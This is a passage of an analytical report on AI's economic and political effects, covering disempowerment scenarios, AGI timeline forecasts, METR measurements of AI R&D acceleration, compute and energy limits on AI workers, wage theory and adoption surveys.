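Governments could also tax AI profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this solves the economic problem by making everyone depend on the state just as it needs them less. People would rely on their votes to protect their payments from the state, and would have no independent income to help them resist if their voting power were threatened. That is a good reason to doubt that redistribution is enough by itself, but not a reason to expect it to fail, since democracies already pay benefits to tens of millions of people who couldn't force them to.

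Resource-rich countries are the closest thing to a test, and their political outcomes have varied widely. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, while several Gulf monarchies have used oil money to avoid sharing power. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that becoming dependent on oil had not generally made them less democratic. If they are right, the link between oil and weaker democracy partly reflects what those countries were like before they came to depend on oil.

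That would be reassuring for established democracies with large AI industries, but it would not help a country that lost its wage taxes to AI and had no AI companies to tax. Drago and Laine expect richer states to be reluctant to extend payments to non-citizens, so the worst outcomes might be in countries that had little say over AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and portray the public as onlookers. People threatened by machines have repeatedly organised, and the professionals whom AI threatens may be better at organising than farm labourers were. He points to the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, which was partly over AI. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, because Europe, China and the United States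 have such different institutions.

Some evidence suggests that resistance can have lasting effects. Caprettini and Voth's 2017 working paper reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas hit by the 1830 riots. This finding deserves less weight than the main result because the published abstract omits it.

Jedlička argues persuasively that people would fight back, but less persuasively that they would win. He concedes that the direct impact of early machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also answer the point about national differences by arguing that countries that limit AI to protect their citizens may fall behind countries that don't. If Jedlička is right about conflict, a quiet loss of power becomes less likely but violent unrest becomes more likely, so his argument gives little reason to expect less total harm.

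Permanent loss of power would require AI to take over nearly all work, institutions to stop responding to people, people to fail to correct this while they still can, and nothing to reverse it later. Because these probabilities multiply, small differences in judgement about each step produce very different overall estimates. Giving each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, yields about 6%, while giving each 20% yields 0.16%. Kulveit and colleagues quote a far higher estimate from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI in a way that ends in extinction. In 2022, AI specialists gave a median estimate of only 3% for extinction from AI by any route this century.

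The steps about institutions and recovery deserve the most scrutiny, because forecasts of AI progress provide little evidence about them. An estimated risk of a fraction of a percent to a few percent seems reasonable, though no data supports any of these numbers. Even the low end would matter a great deal to anyone who gives weight to whether harm is permanent.

### How the three harms affect one another

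The estimates so far assume that each harm happens separately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes mass unemployment as a systemic risk, as Bengio and colleagues do, but stresses that most real cases will combine several causes. For example, competition between companies drives both layoffs and hasty deployment.

Foster argues that mass unemployment would weaken the response to dangerous AI. The divided parliaments that follow banking crises lend this some support, and the same weakness would make misuse harder to handle. Mass layoffs could also leave biologists and programmers desperate enough to sell their skills to dangerous buyers. The United States, Japan, Russia and the European Community feared something similar in the early 1990s, when they set up a centre to fund civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists so that unpaid scientists would not sell their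 skills elsewhere.

Even a small effect of this kind could exceed the direct death toll of job loss. If a jobs crisis added one percentage point to the chance of a pandemic that killed 1% of the population, it would add 20,000 expected deaths in the hypothetical country. Job loss would take 20 months to cause that many deaths directly, at a rate of 12,000 extra deaths a year among 10 million displaced workers. Nobody has measured the true increase, which could be one point, a tenth of a point or zero.

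Automation also replaces people who could stop misuse or rogue AI. Someone who tries to seize power needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and an AI system that misbehaves is easier to shut down when people still know how to do its job. Drago and Laine think the net effect on coups is unclear, because control of AI armies would be more centralised but governments could design the software to limit who can give orders.

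Disruption could instead make misuse and rogue AI less likely by bringing regulation earlier. Voters who have never thought about rogue AI will notice when their neighbours lose their jobs, and a government that slows the deployment of the most capable systems to protect employment would also gain time for safety work. The benefit depends on the kind of regulation. A tax on automated jobs would not stop someone from designing a pathogen, and a rule that protects one profession may not affect the most dangerous systems.

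A major AI-assisted attack could also change how AI affects jobs and political power. Governments might respond by restricting AI, which would save jobs for a while. Or they might concentrate AI in a few trusted hands, which Drago and Laine consider one of the main routes to ordinary people losing power. This is partly why they want to harden society against attacks.

Visible but manageable disruption seems more likely to reduce the other risks, because institutions still work well enough to respond. A severe crisis is more likely to increase them. This is a judgement, and the historical studies address only parts of it.

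### Whether this harm is economic

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart in which widespread AI displaces people from their jobs until they can't afford to survive. It classifies this outcome as "gradual loss of control", even though the cause is job loss. An analyst could therefore classify the same event by its cause, as economic disruption, or group it with rogue AI because of its outcome.

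The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't fit well under either rogue AI or economic disruption. It isn't rogue AI as usually defined, because they say it could happen without any AI system seeking power. It also doesn't require economic hardship, since people could lose their influence while growing richer. Some of the causes they describe aren't economic, such as AI companions that change what people believe and AI systems that draft laws too complex for citizens to understand.

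How permanent loss of power is classified matters when it affects funding. If a funder counts it as economic harm, a retraining programme will seem to reduce an existential risk, although it might do nothing about automated policing or concentrated control of AI. It is better to classify the risk by what would prevent it. The risk belongs with economic disruption if steady incomes would keep people from losing power. If people would lose power even with generous incomes, it needs a separate entry, along with policies aimed at control of the state and of AI.

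The speed of job loss is another reason to treat political breakdown and permanent loss of power separately. AI could take over work gradually over fifty years, as people retired and nobody was hired to replace them, without ever causing a jobs crisis, and the public could still end up with no leverage.

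## Estimating when AI could do most work and whether there is enough hardware

How quickly AI could take over work depends on when an AI system can first do a job and when enough copies of it can run to replace the people who do that job. Most published forecasts are about the first date. But an AI that can do everything a lawyer does will displace few lawyers if the world's data centres can run only ten thousand copies of it.

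### Forecasts of AGI

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed its panel in April and May. To count as AGI, a system had to be on sale and outperform 90% of the professionals in every non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their tasks. The system could cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

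The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century moves the experts' median date to the late 2050s.

Under the cost limit, an AI worker in the hypothetical country could cost $250,000 a year and still qualify as AGI, although the average worker there earns $50,000. Almost no employer would replace anyone at that price, so by this definition alone, AGI would arrive before employers replace workers with it.

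In July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a much earlier median of November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. Their question uses different criteria, which include passing a long Turing test and assembling a model car. A system that met them would need some skill with robots but might still be unable to do most office jobs.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

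| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than 90% of professionals at non-physical work, at up to five times the cost | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | AI that passes a set of tests, including one with a robot | November 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |

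### How long a task AI can finish

Much of the disagreement is about how to read one series of measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates each model by the length of task it can complete. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and has the model try the same tasks. It then fits a curve to find the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. A "two-hour time horizon" therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the AI usually finishes much faster.

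A long time horizon doesn't mean that AI can do whole jobs. METR's tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. The people METR timed were new to each project, so an experienced employee would need less time. METR also found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a full working year in mid-2028. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, estimates that task length grew about threefold a year before 2024. It predicts that the current pace will slow once companies use a sizable share of their compute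 for reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. At the pre-2024 pace, AI would reach year-long tasks in about mid-2030.

The trend also depends on which tasks METR includes. When METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the estimated growth from about tenfold to about seventeenfold a year.

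A bigger problem is that nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can automate a job. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any finite length corresponds to a fully automated programmer. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's evidence on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some of the new tasks required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

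Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Hong tested six models, including the two that score highest on Epoch's capability index, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. The tasks come from only one research group, but they are closer to ordinary office work than most coding tests are.

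### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI could improve much faster than past trends suggest if it takes over the research that improves it. To assess how much AI research and development had accelerated at Anthropic, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

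Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is that scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

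METR also guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't fully check this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that ability jumped once and the pace otherwise didn't change. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

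A small experiment gives some independent support. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make AI training code run faster, using either a newer or an older Claude model assigned at random. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this was a pilot with one clearly scored task. Researchers also have to choose what to work on and wait for experiments to finish, so speeding up one part of their work by 1.8 times speeds up the whole by less.

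Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) describes a report in which Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant acceleration at the company, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview covered by The News International in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

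Both reports could be right about their own company, since the companies may use AI differently and the reports measure progress with different indices. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that Anthropic may be unusual. An analyst should probably assume some acceleration across the industry, but less than a doubling.

AI is speeding up AI research, but that does not mean it can do the research alone. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

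### Why the forecasts are so far apart

Suppose the experts' median of 2050 assumed that progress would continue at its old pace. If AI then improved twice as fast from now on, the remaining 24 years would shrink to 12, and AGI would arrive in 2038. For AGI to arrive in 2027 or 2028, the pace has to keep rising as better AI does more of the research, or AGI has to be much closer than the experts think. The main question is whether this feedback continues or is held back by something AI can't speed up, such as getting enough compute for experiments or judging well which ones to run.

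Timing also explains some of the gap. The experts answered six months before METR's assessment, which Lifland and colleagues name as the biggest reason for their new dates. As recently as August, the acceleration they now infer had less than a 4% chance under the most aggressive version of their model.

That is a large change in three months, and the group has also erred in the other direction. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was only about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. Their dates deserve attention, but one new report can evidently shift them by a year or more.

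More cautious forecasters have been less accurate recently. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that the longest task AI could do with 80% reliability would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

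This is a good reason to move the expert dates earlier, but not all the way to 2027. The forecasts Todd checked cover a short period in which AI improved fastest at work that computers can check. Evidence from METR and Epoch AI suggests that it is improving more slowly at other work.

### How many AI workers the hardware can run

The number of people that a given amount of hardware could replace comes from a simple division:

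AI workers = compute available for running models ÷ compute that one worker's output requires

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses 2025 figures to estimate that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) for running models. OpenAI used the other 56% of its compute for training and experiments. The chips for running models could produce about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of text slightly shorter than a word) a day.

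The harder part is how many tokens one worker is worth. Epoch AI tries two methods:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by that gives about 80 million workers.
- On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens to do an hour of human work, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day. That gives between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

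Epoch AI's combined estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. A third method, comparing the chips with the estimated computing power of the human brain, gives only about 100,000. The combined estimate covers only tasks the AI can already do, so it measures what the hardware would allow if the software were good enough.

Suppose the hypothetical country had those 480,000 chips to itself. About half of its 100 million workers have office jobs, if it resembles the United States in Citrini's essay. If an AI could do all of that work at Epoch AI's median efficiency, the chips could run enough of it to replace 7 million people, or 14% of the office workers. The other 43 million would keep their jobs for the time being because there would be too few chips to replace them.

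How long that protection lasts depends on growth. Capacity would double every year if the country simply doubled its number of chips. It would grow fivefold if software also became 2.5 times as efficient each year, a rate that Korinek cites for training models. (Efficiency in running them may improve at a different rate.)

| Starting assumption | AI workers at first | Years to reach 50 million, doubling yearly | Years to reach 50 million, growing fivefold yearly |
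|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median | 7 million | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Ten times more compute per worker | 700,000 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Bottom of Epoch AI's range | 400,000 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Ten times less compute per worker | 70 million | 0 | 0 |

The second row may be the most realistic for the first AI that can do most jobs. Developers often get better results by letting a model think longer, which uses more compute per answer, so the first system to reach a new level of ability may be expensive to run. Even so, the longest delay in the table, seven years, is short compared with the gap between the AGI forecasts.

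Milkweed's *Compute as People* estimates that an hour of expert work takes half an hour on an H100. At that rate, a chip running all day would do 48 hours of work, or six eight-hour shifts, compared with about 15 at Epoch AI's median, which is a modest gap for estimates on this subject.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a far higher number because it assumes large gains in efficiency. It projects that by the end of 2027, a leading company will use only 6% of its compute to run a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. Those copies would do as much thinking as 50 million people working around the clock, or 150 million working eight-hour days. If this forecast is right, a shortage of hardware would hardly delay AI from doing most work.

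Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world has about 20 million H100 equivalents. If 44% of them ran models, as at OpenAI, they could do the work of 53 million people at Milkweed's rate or about 130 million at Epoch AI's. Milkweed estimates there are roughly a billion knowledge workers worldwide, so current hardware could replace 5 to 13% of them.

In practice, the leading companies couldn't immediately use all of this hardware. Epoch AI thinks much of what they don't use probably goes to smaller developers, openly available models and AI for other purposes, such as recommending videos or studying proteins. But OpenAI and Anthropic may use a much larger share within a few years, and an AI that could do a lawyer's work would let them outbid most other users.

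### Electricity

Chips also need power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment can double that, so 480,000 of them would use about 0.7 gigawatts, or slightly under 100 watts for each of 7 million AI workers.

The country would need 4.8 gigawatts to run 50 million AI workers, the output of about five large nuclear reactors. If it used as much electricity per person as the United States, that would be less than 2% of its total. If each AI worker needed ten times as much compute, the country would need 48 gigawatts, or about 17% of the total. New power stations and grid connections often take years to build, so a shortage of electricity could then delay deployment even if chip production kept up with demand.

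Most energy forecasts start from planned data centres, so they would miss the demand from AI work on the scale that ambitious scenarios imply. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead starts from the amount of work in those scenarios and estimates how much power it would take. Its author, an energy engineer who is new to AI hardware, presents the model as an exploration, not a forecast.

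### Robots and physical work

None of these numbers covers jobs that also require physical work, such as nursing, building and cleaning. Korinek expects robots that can do any human task to take more than five years, so they would arrive after AGI if AGI comes soon, although AGI could then help design them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts a similar lag in scientific research, with physical work advancing less than digital work by 2030.

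Factories also have to build robots one at a time. A robot that worked 20 hours a day, seven days a week, could replace three and a half people who work 40 hours a week, so the hypothetical country would need about 14 million robots to replace its 50 million physical workers. The whole world currently installs around half a million industrial robots a year, mostly arms bolted to a factory floor. If that many general-purpose robots went to this one country every year, replacing those workers would take 28 years. If production doubled each year, it would still take almost five years.

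An analyst should therefore estimate office work and physical work separately. A forecast that AI will do "most work" by 2030 is much more believable if it means most office work.

### What people earn once AI can do their job

If AI can do a job, an employer will not pay a person much more than the AI would cost. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) turns this into a general result about wages. In its model, AGI means that compute can do every kind of work, although some kinds take a lot of it. Compute is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

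He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or live entertainment, is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, at least alongside people. From then on, the wage for a skill used in that work is:

wage = *A* × *CEU*

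Here *CEU* is the compute needed to copy the worker at the most compute-intensive task they can do, and *A* is the value of what one more unit of compute can produce. The wage can't stay higher, because employers would switch to AI. It can't stay lower, because hiring the person would free compute worth more than the wage, so employers would compete to hire them. People who do supplementary work that AI leaves to them earn less than this amount, since AI would take over their work if they cost more.

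For example, suppose copying an hour of someone's work takes half an hour on an H100, as Milkweed estimates. If using the chip costs $3 an hour, that person's work is worth $1.50 an hour. If AI can do most jobs but chips are scarce, companies will bid up the price of using them. At $50 an hour, the same person would earn $25 an hour, which is the average wage in the hypothetical country. Scarce hardware therefore protects wages as well as jobs, but less so as chips become plentiful.

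Less intuitively, Restrepo finds that total wages don't fall. He imagines sending a small group of workers to a zone without AGI, where they produce what they did before. If they earned less in the AGI economy than they could produce in the zone, moving them there would increase total output. But in a competitive market, output is already as high as it can be, so workers as a group must earn at least as much as before. Their share of national income still shrinks towards zero, because the income from compute grows without limit.

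This result applies to the total, so some workers could still lose heavily while others gain. It also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. Restrepo, who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, says the argument fails if production also needs another scarce resource, because the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for it.

### Whether wages could fall below subsistence

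The argument that wages could fall below subsistence starts from that exception. Korinek compares AGI with the period before the Industrial Revolution, when land was scarce, population grew to the limit of what the land could feed, and most people earned just enough to survive. Machines would add to the supply of labour much as population growth did, but they need no food. The value of labour could therefore fall below what a person needs to live, which could not last long when all workers were human.

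An example shows why land and energy matter so much. Suppose a worker earns $50,000 and needs $10,000 to survive, and AI then cuts the price of all labour to a twenty-fifth of its old level. The worker's pay falls to $2,000. Restrepo's reassurance holds if labour is the only cost of food and housing, because the cost of survival then also falls to a twenty-fifth, or $400, and the worker is exactly as well off as before.

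Now suppose that $2,000 of the original $10,000 paid for land and energy, and that their prices stay the same. The rest falls from $8,000 to $320, so survival costs $2,320. The worker earns $2,000, which is too little to live on, even though land and energy made up only a fifth of the original cost of living and did not become more expensive. If data centres and robot factories bid up the price of land and energy, the shortfall would be larger.

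Restrepo replies that AGI would also increase the supply of energy and usable land, for example by making power plants cheaper to build. Even if it didn't, he argues, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. He concludes that people as a group can't become poorer, because they own the land as well as their labour.

The first reply is plausible for energy but weaker for land where people want to live. The second reply helps only people who own land or receive a share of the income from it. Someone who rents and has only their labour to sell could still end up with too little to live on while the country's total income rose, unless taxes or benefits made up the difference.

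A general fall in wages below subsistence would probably come later than office layoffs, because it would require cheap, capable robots in very large numbers as well as AGI. As long as people are better or cheaper than robots at physical work, displaced office workers can compete for it, which would lower pay for that work but leave a demand for human labour.

### If capability comes first

If AI can do most jobs before there are enough chips, companies have to ration AI. Restrepo calls this a "compute-binding" transition. In his model, AI takes over each worker's least compute-intensive tasks first, and the worker moves to the remaining ones. Wages in each occupation change without sudden jumps, and total wages rise throughout.

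AI companies might also keep much of the compute for themselves. When Restrepo adds scientific research to the model, the best plan starts by giving research more than its long-run share, because discoveries make all later production more efficient. A company that used its first capable AI mainly to improve AI would displace fewer office workers at first, but more of them soon afterwards.

Gradual job displacement can still be very fast. In the hypothetical country, where chips double every year, the number of AI workers would grow from 7 million to 14 million, 28 million and then 56 million. AI could therefore take over 7 million office jobs at once, another 7 million in the first year, 14 million in the second and the last 22 million in the third. Rationing would give the country some warning, but nearly half of the displacement would come in the final year.

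### If hardware comes first

The change is more abrupt if the hardware is ready before the AI is. Companies are already building data centres for today's AI, and the same chips could run a better model as soon as someone trained one. AI safety researchers call this a hardware overhang. The chips used to train the model add to the overhang, since they can run copies once training ends.

Restrepo calls this case an "algorithm-binding" transition. Companies automate a task as soon as AI can do it, so employment in that task drops at once. People whose tasks AI can't yet do may earn a large premium because their skills are the last bottleneck to growth. When AI learns the last of those tasks, their pay falls suddenly to the cost of the compute that does the same work. A programmer's pay, for example, could rise for years and then collapse after a single AI release.

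If the hypothetical country's data centres could run 50 million AI workers, a single software update could make it possible to automate every office job. The remaining delay would come from regulators and from employers, who need time to adopt a new system.

Which order is more likely depends mainly on when AGI arrives. The global estimate of 53 to 130 million AI workers is based on hardware from around the end of 2025. If capacity doubles every year, it would support a billion AI workers, enough for all knowledge work, between about the end of 2028 and early 2030. If the first AGI needs ten times as much compute per worker, that would happen a little over three years later.

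On these assumptions, there would be too few chips if AGI arrived in 2027, but more than enough already running if it arrived in the late 2030s or in 2050. A later date gives governments longer to prepare but makes the change itself more sudden. A crash in AI investment would slow the construction of new data centres, but existing ones would remain and probably become cheaper to use.

For physical work, the software is more likely to come before the hardware, because employers are unlikely to buy millions of general-purpose robots until software can make them useful. The exception would be machines that people buy for a narrower purpose, such as cars whose cameras and computers are good enough that a later software update could make them self-driving.

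## Estimating how regulation and adoption change the date

Software has been able to read some medical scans accurately for years, yet hospitals still employ radiologists. According to Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, most tools recognise only abnormalities that are common in their training data, and they often do worse outside test conditions. Regulators and medical insurers have also been reluctant to approve or cover systems that work without a doctor. And radiologists spend most of their time on work other than reading scans, such as talking to patients and colleagues. Better models will fix the technical limits but not necessarily remove the other obstacles, so people may keep a job for years after AI becomes able to do it.

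### From an able system to a lost job

Suppose an insurance company learns that an AI can do 60% of what its claims clerks do. It first has to buy the system, which requires a budget, a security review and a contract. A government agency would usually have to invite competing bids as well. Buying the system doesn't by itself make any clerk redundant, because each still has 40% of a job. To save money, the company has to rearrange the remaining work so that four clerks can do what is left of ten clerks' jobs. It may then discover that the work depended on things nobody had written down, such as which garages inflate their bills.

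Liability can slow adoption even if the AI is accurate. Until a company knows who pays when the system wrongly rejects a claim, it will probably have a person check each decision. If checking takes half as long as deciding, the AI saves at most half of the staff time. In medicine, law and other licensed professions, the law may require a qualified person to sign off on the AI's work.

Customers can also slow the automation of a job. Lifts that needed no operator existed by about 1900, but many passengers distrusted them, and operators remained common in large buildings until the 1950s.

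These obstacles help explain why exposure studies are a poor guide to timing. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions from such studies with what nearly 14,000 American workers said they did. According to a summary published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, the predictions implied that 61% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 16.8% do, probably because they handle private records. Among laundry and dry-cleaning workers, 49% use it, about twice the predicted share.

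### How much people and firms use AI now

The newest figures for AI adoption, meaning its spread into work, range from 16% to nearly 90%. Those for workers measure different things. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports daily use, while Bick and colleagues count everyone who uses generative AI for their job. The FRED Blog, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses the same survey as Bick and colleagues but reports how many people used it that way in the past week.

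The official US source on firms' AI use is a survey that the Census Bureau runs every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the results. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the survey with figures from the consultancy McKinsey and from Ramp, which manages other companies' spending. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

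| Source | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 16% | US employees who use AI daily, August 2026 |
| FRED Blog | 39.2% | US workers who used generative AI for work in the past week, second quarter of 2026 |
| Bick and colleagues | 45% | US workers who use generative AI for their job, May 2026 |
| Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | 25.0% | US firms that used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026 |
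| Ramp, in Benaich | 55.9% | Ramp's US customers that paid for AI in September 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | Firms in four countries that actively use AI, published in early 2026 |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | Nearly 90% | Survey respondents worldwide whose organisations regularly use AI, mid-2026 |

The Census figure is low mainly because most firms are small. The survey gives a ten-person landscaping company the same weight as a bank with 40,000 staff (Brown, 2026, *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32% of workers. By October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*).

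Workers can also use a free chatbot without their employer knowing, which raises the worker figures but not the firm figures. Ramp's data also miss free tools, and its customers aren't typical firms, so FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) is wrong to describe the Ramp figure as a share of "all businesses".

Job loss depends more on how much work AI does than on how many people use it. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that generative AI accounted for 6.3% of US work hours in May and saved time equal to 2.2% of work hours. At those rates, the hypothetical country would have 45 million users, but employers would cut only 2.2 million jobs even if they turned every saved hour into job cuts.

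AI has begun to replace some human labor, though. In a July survey for Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, a fifth of US workers said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor.

The share of US firms using AI rose from 17.3% to 25.0% in a year. At that pace, half would use it by early 2030. In October, following an executive order, the Census Bureau reworded its question to ask about "Super Intelligence", but the result barely changed. Workers' use is growing in most surveys, although Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes a decline in one.

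Firms have so far predicted their own AI adoption well over short periods. Last winter, 22% expected to be using AI within six months, and 21.7% were using it in late June. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that firms' plans for the first half of 2025 were also about right. An analyst can therefore use these plans to forecast adoption about six months ahead, at least while adoption stays this steady.

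### Will it take decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only the first step. They expect the economic effects to take decades.

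Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by installing them in existing buildings. The large gains came after they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they organised, hired and trained workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had made. After errors like that, a hospital has good reason to test the next tool slowly.

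The best evidence against them is how quickly people took up generative AI. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that in late 2024, about two years after ChatGPT launched, 27% of US workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Workplace adoption was faster than it was for the personal computer, counting from each technology's first mass-market product.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the comparison is unfair because computers were expensive and a chatbot can be free. They also say that people used AI too little for it to matter much, for 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours in August 2024. The point about price still holds. The point about use is weaker now that the estimate is 6.3%, although a change in the survey questions makes the two figures hard to compare.

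Another weakness of the electricity precedent is that factory owners had to put up new buildings, whereas most office workers already have the computer they need. A developer can also improve the AI for all its users on the same day. New firms could skip the reorganisation by designing their work around AI from the start. If they took customers from older firms, people at those firms would lose their jobs even if their managers never adopted AI.

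The date of disruption depends heavily on whether AI can also remove the obstacles to its own adoption, for example by documenting undocumented work or managing the reorganisation. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) allows that his framework might fail after a discontinuity such as AI improving itself, but he still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) repeat in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change will determine the pace of adoption.

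Adoption will probably lag well behind capability, but a 40-year lag looks too long for office work. Roughly 80% of software developers already use AI in their jobs. For unlicensed office work, three to ten years between AI being able to do the work and large job losses is a more reasonable range, though it is based on judgement rather than measurement.

### Which rules delay what

Rules on releasing models can delay disruption in every occupation at once, but mostly only for as long as a safety review takes. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in the US Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The government almost certainly could not block a model whose main danger was economic disruption.

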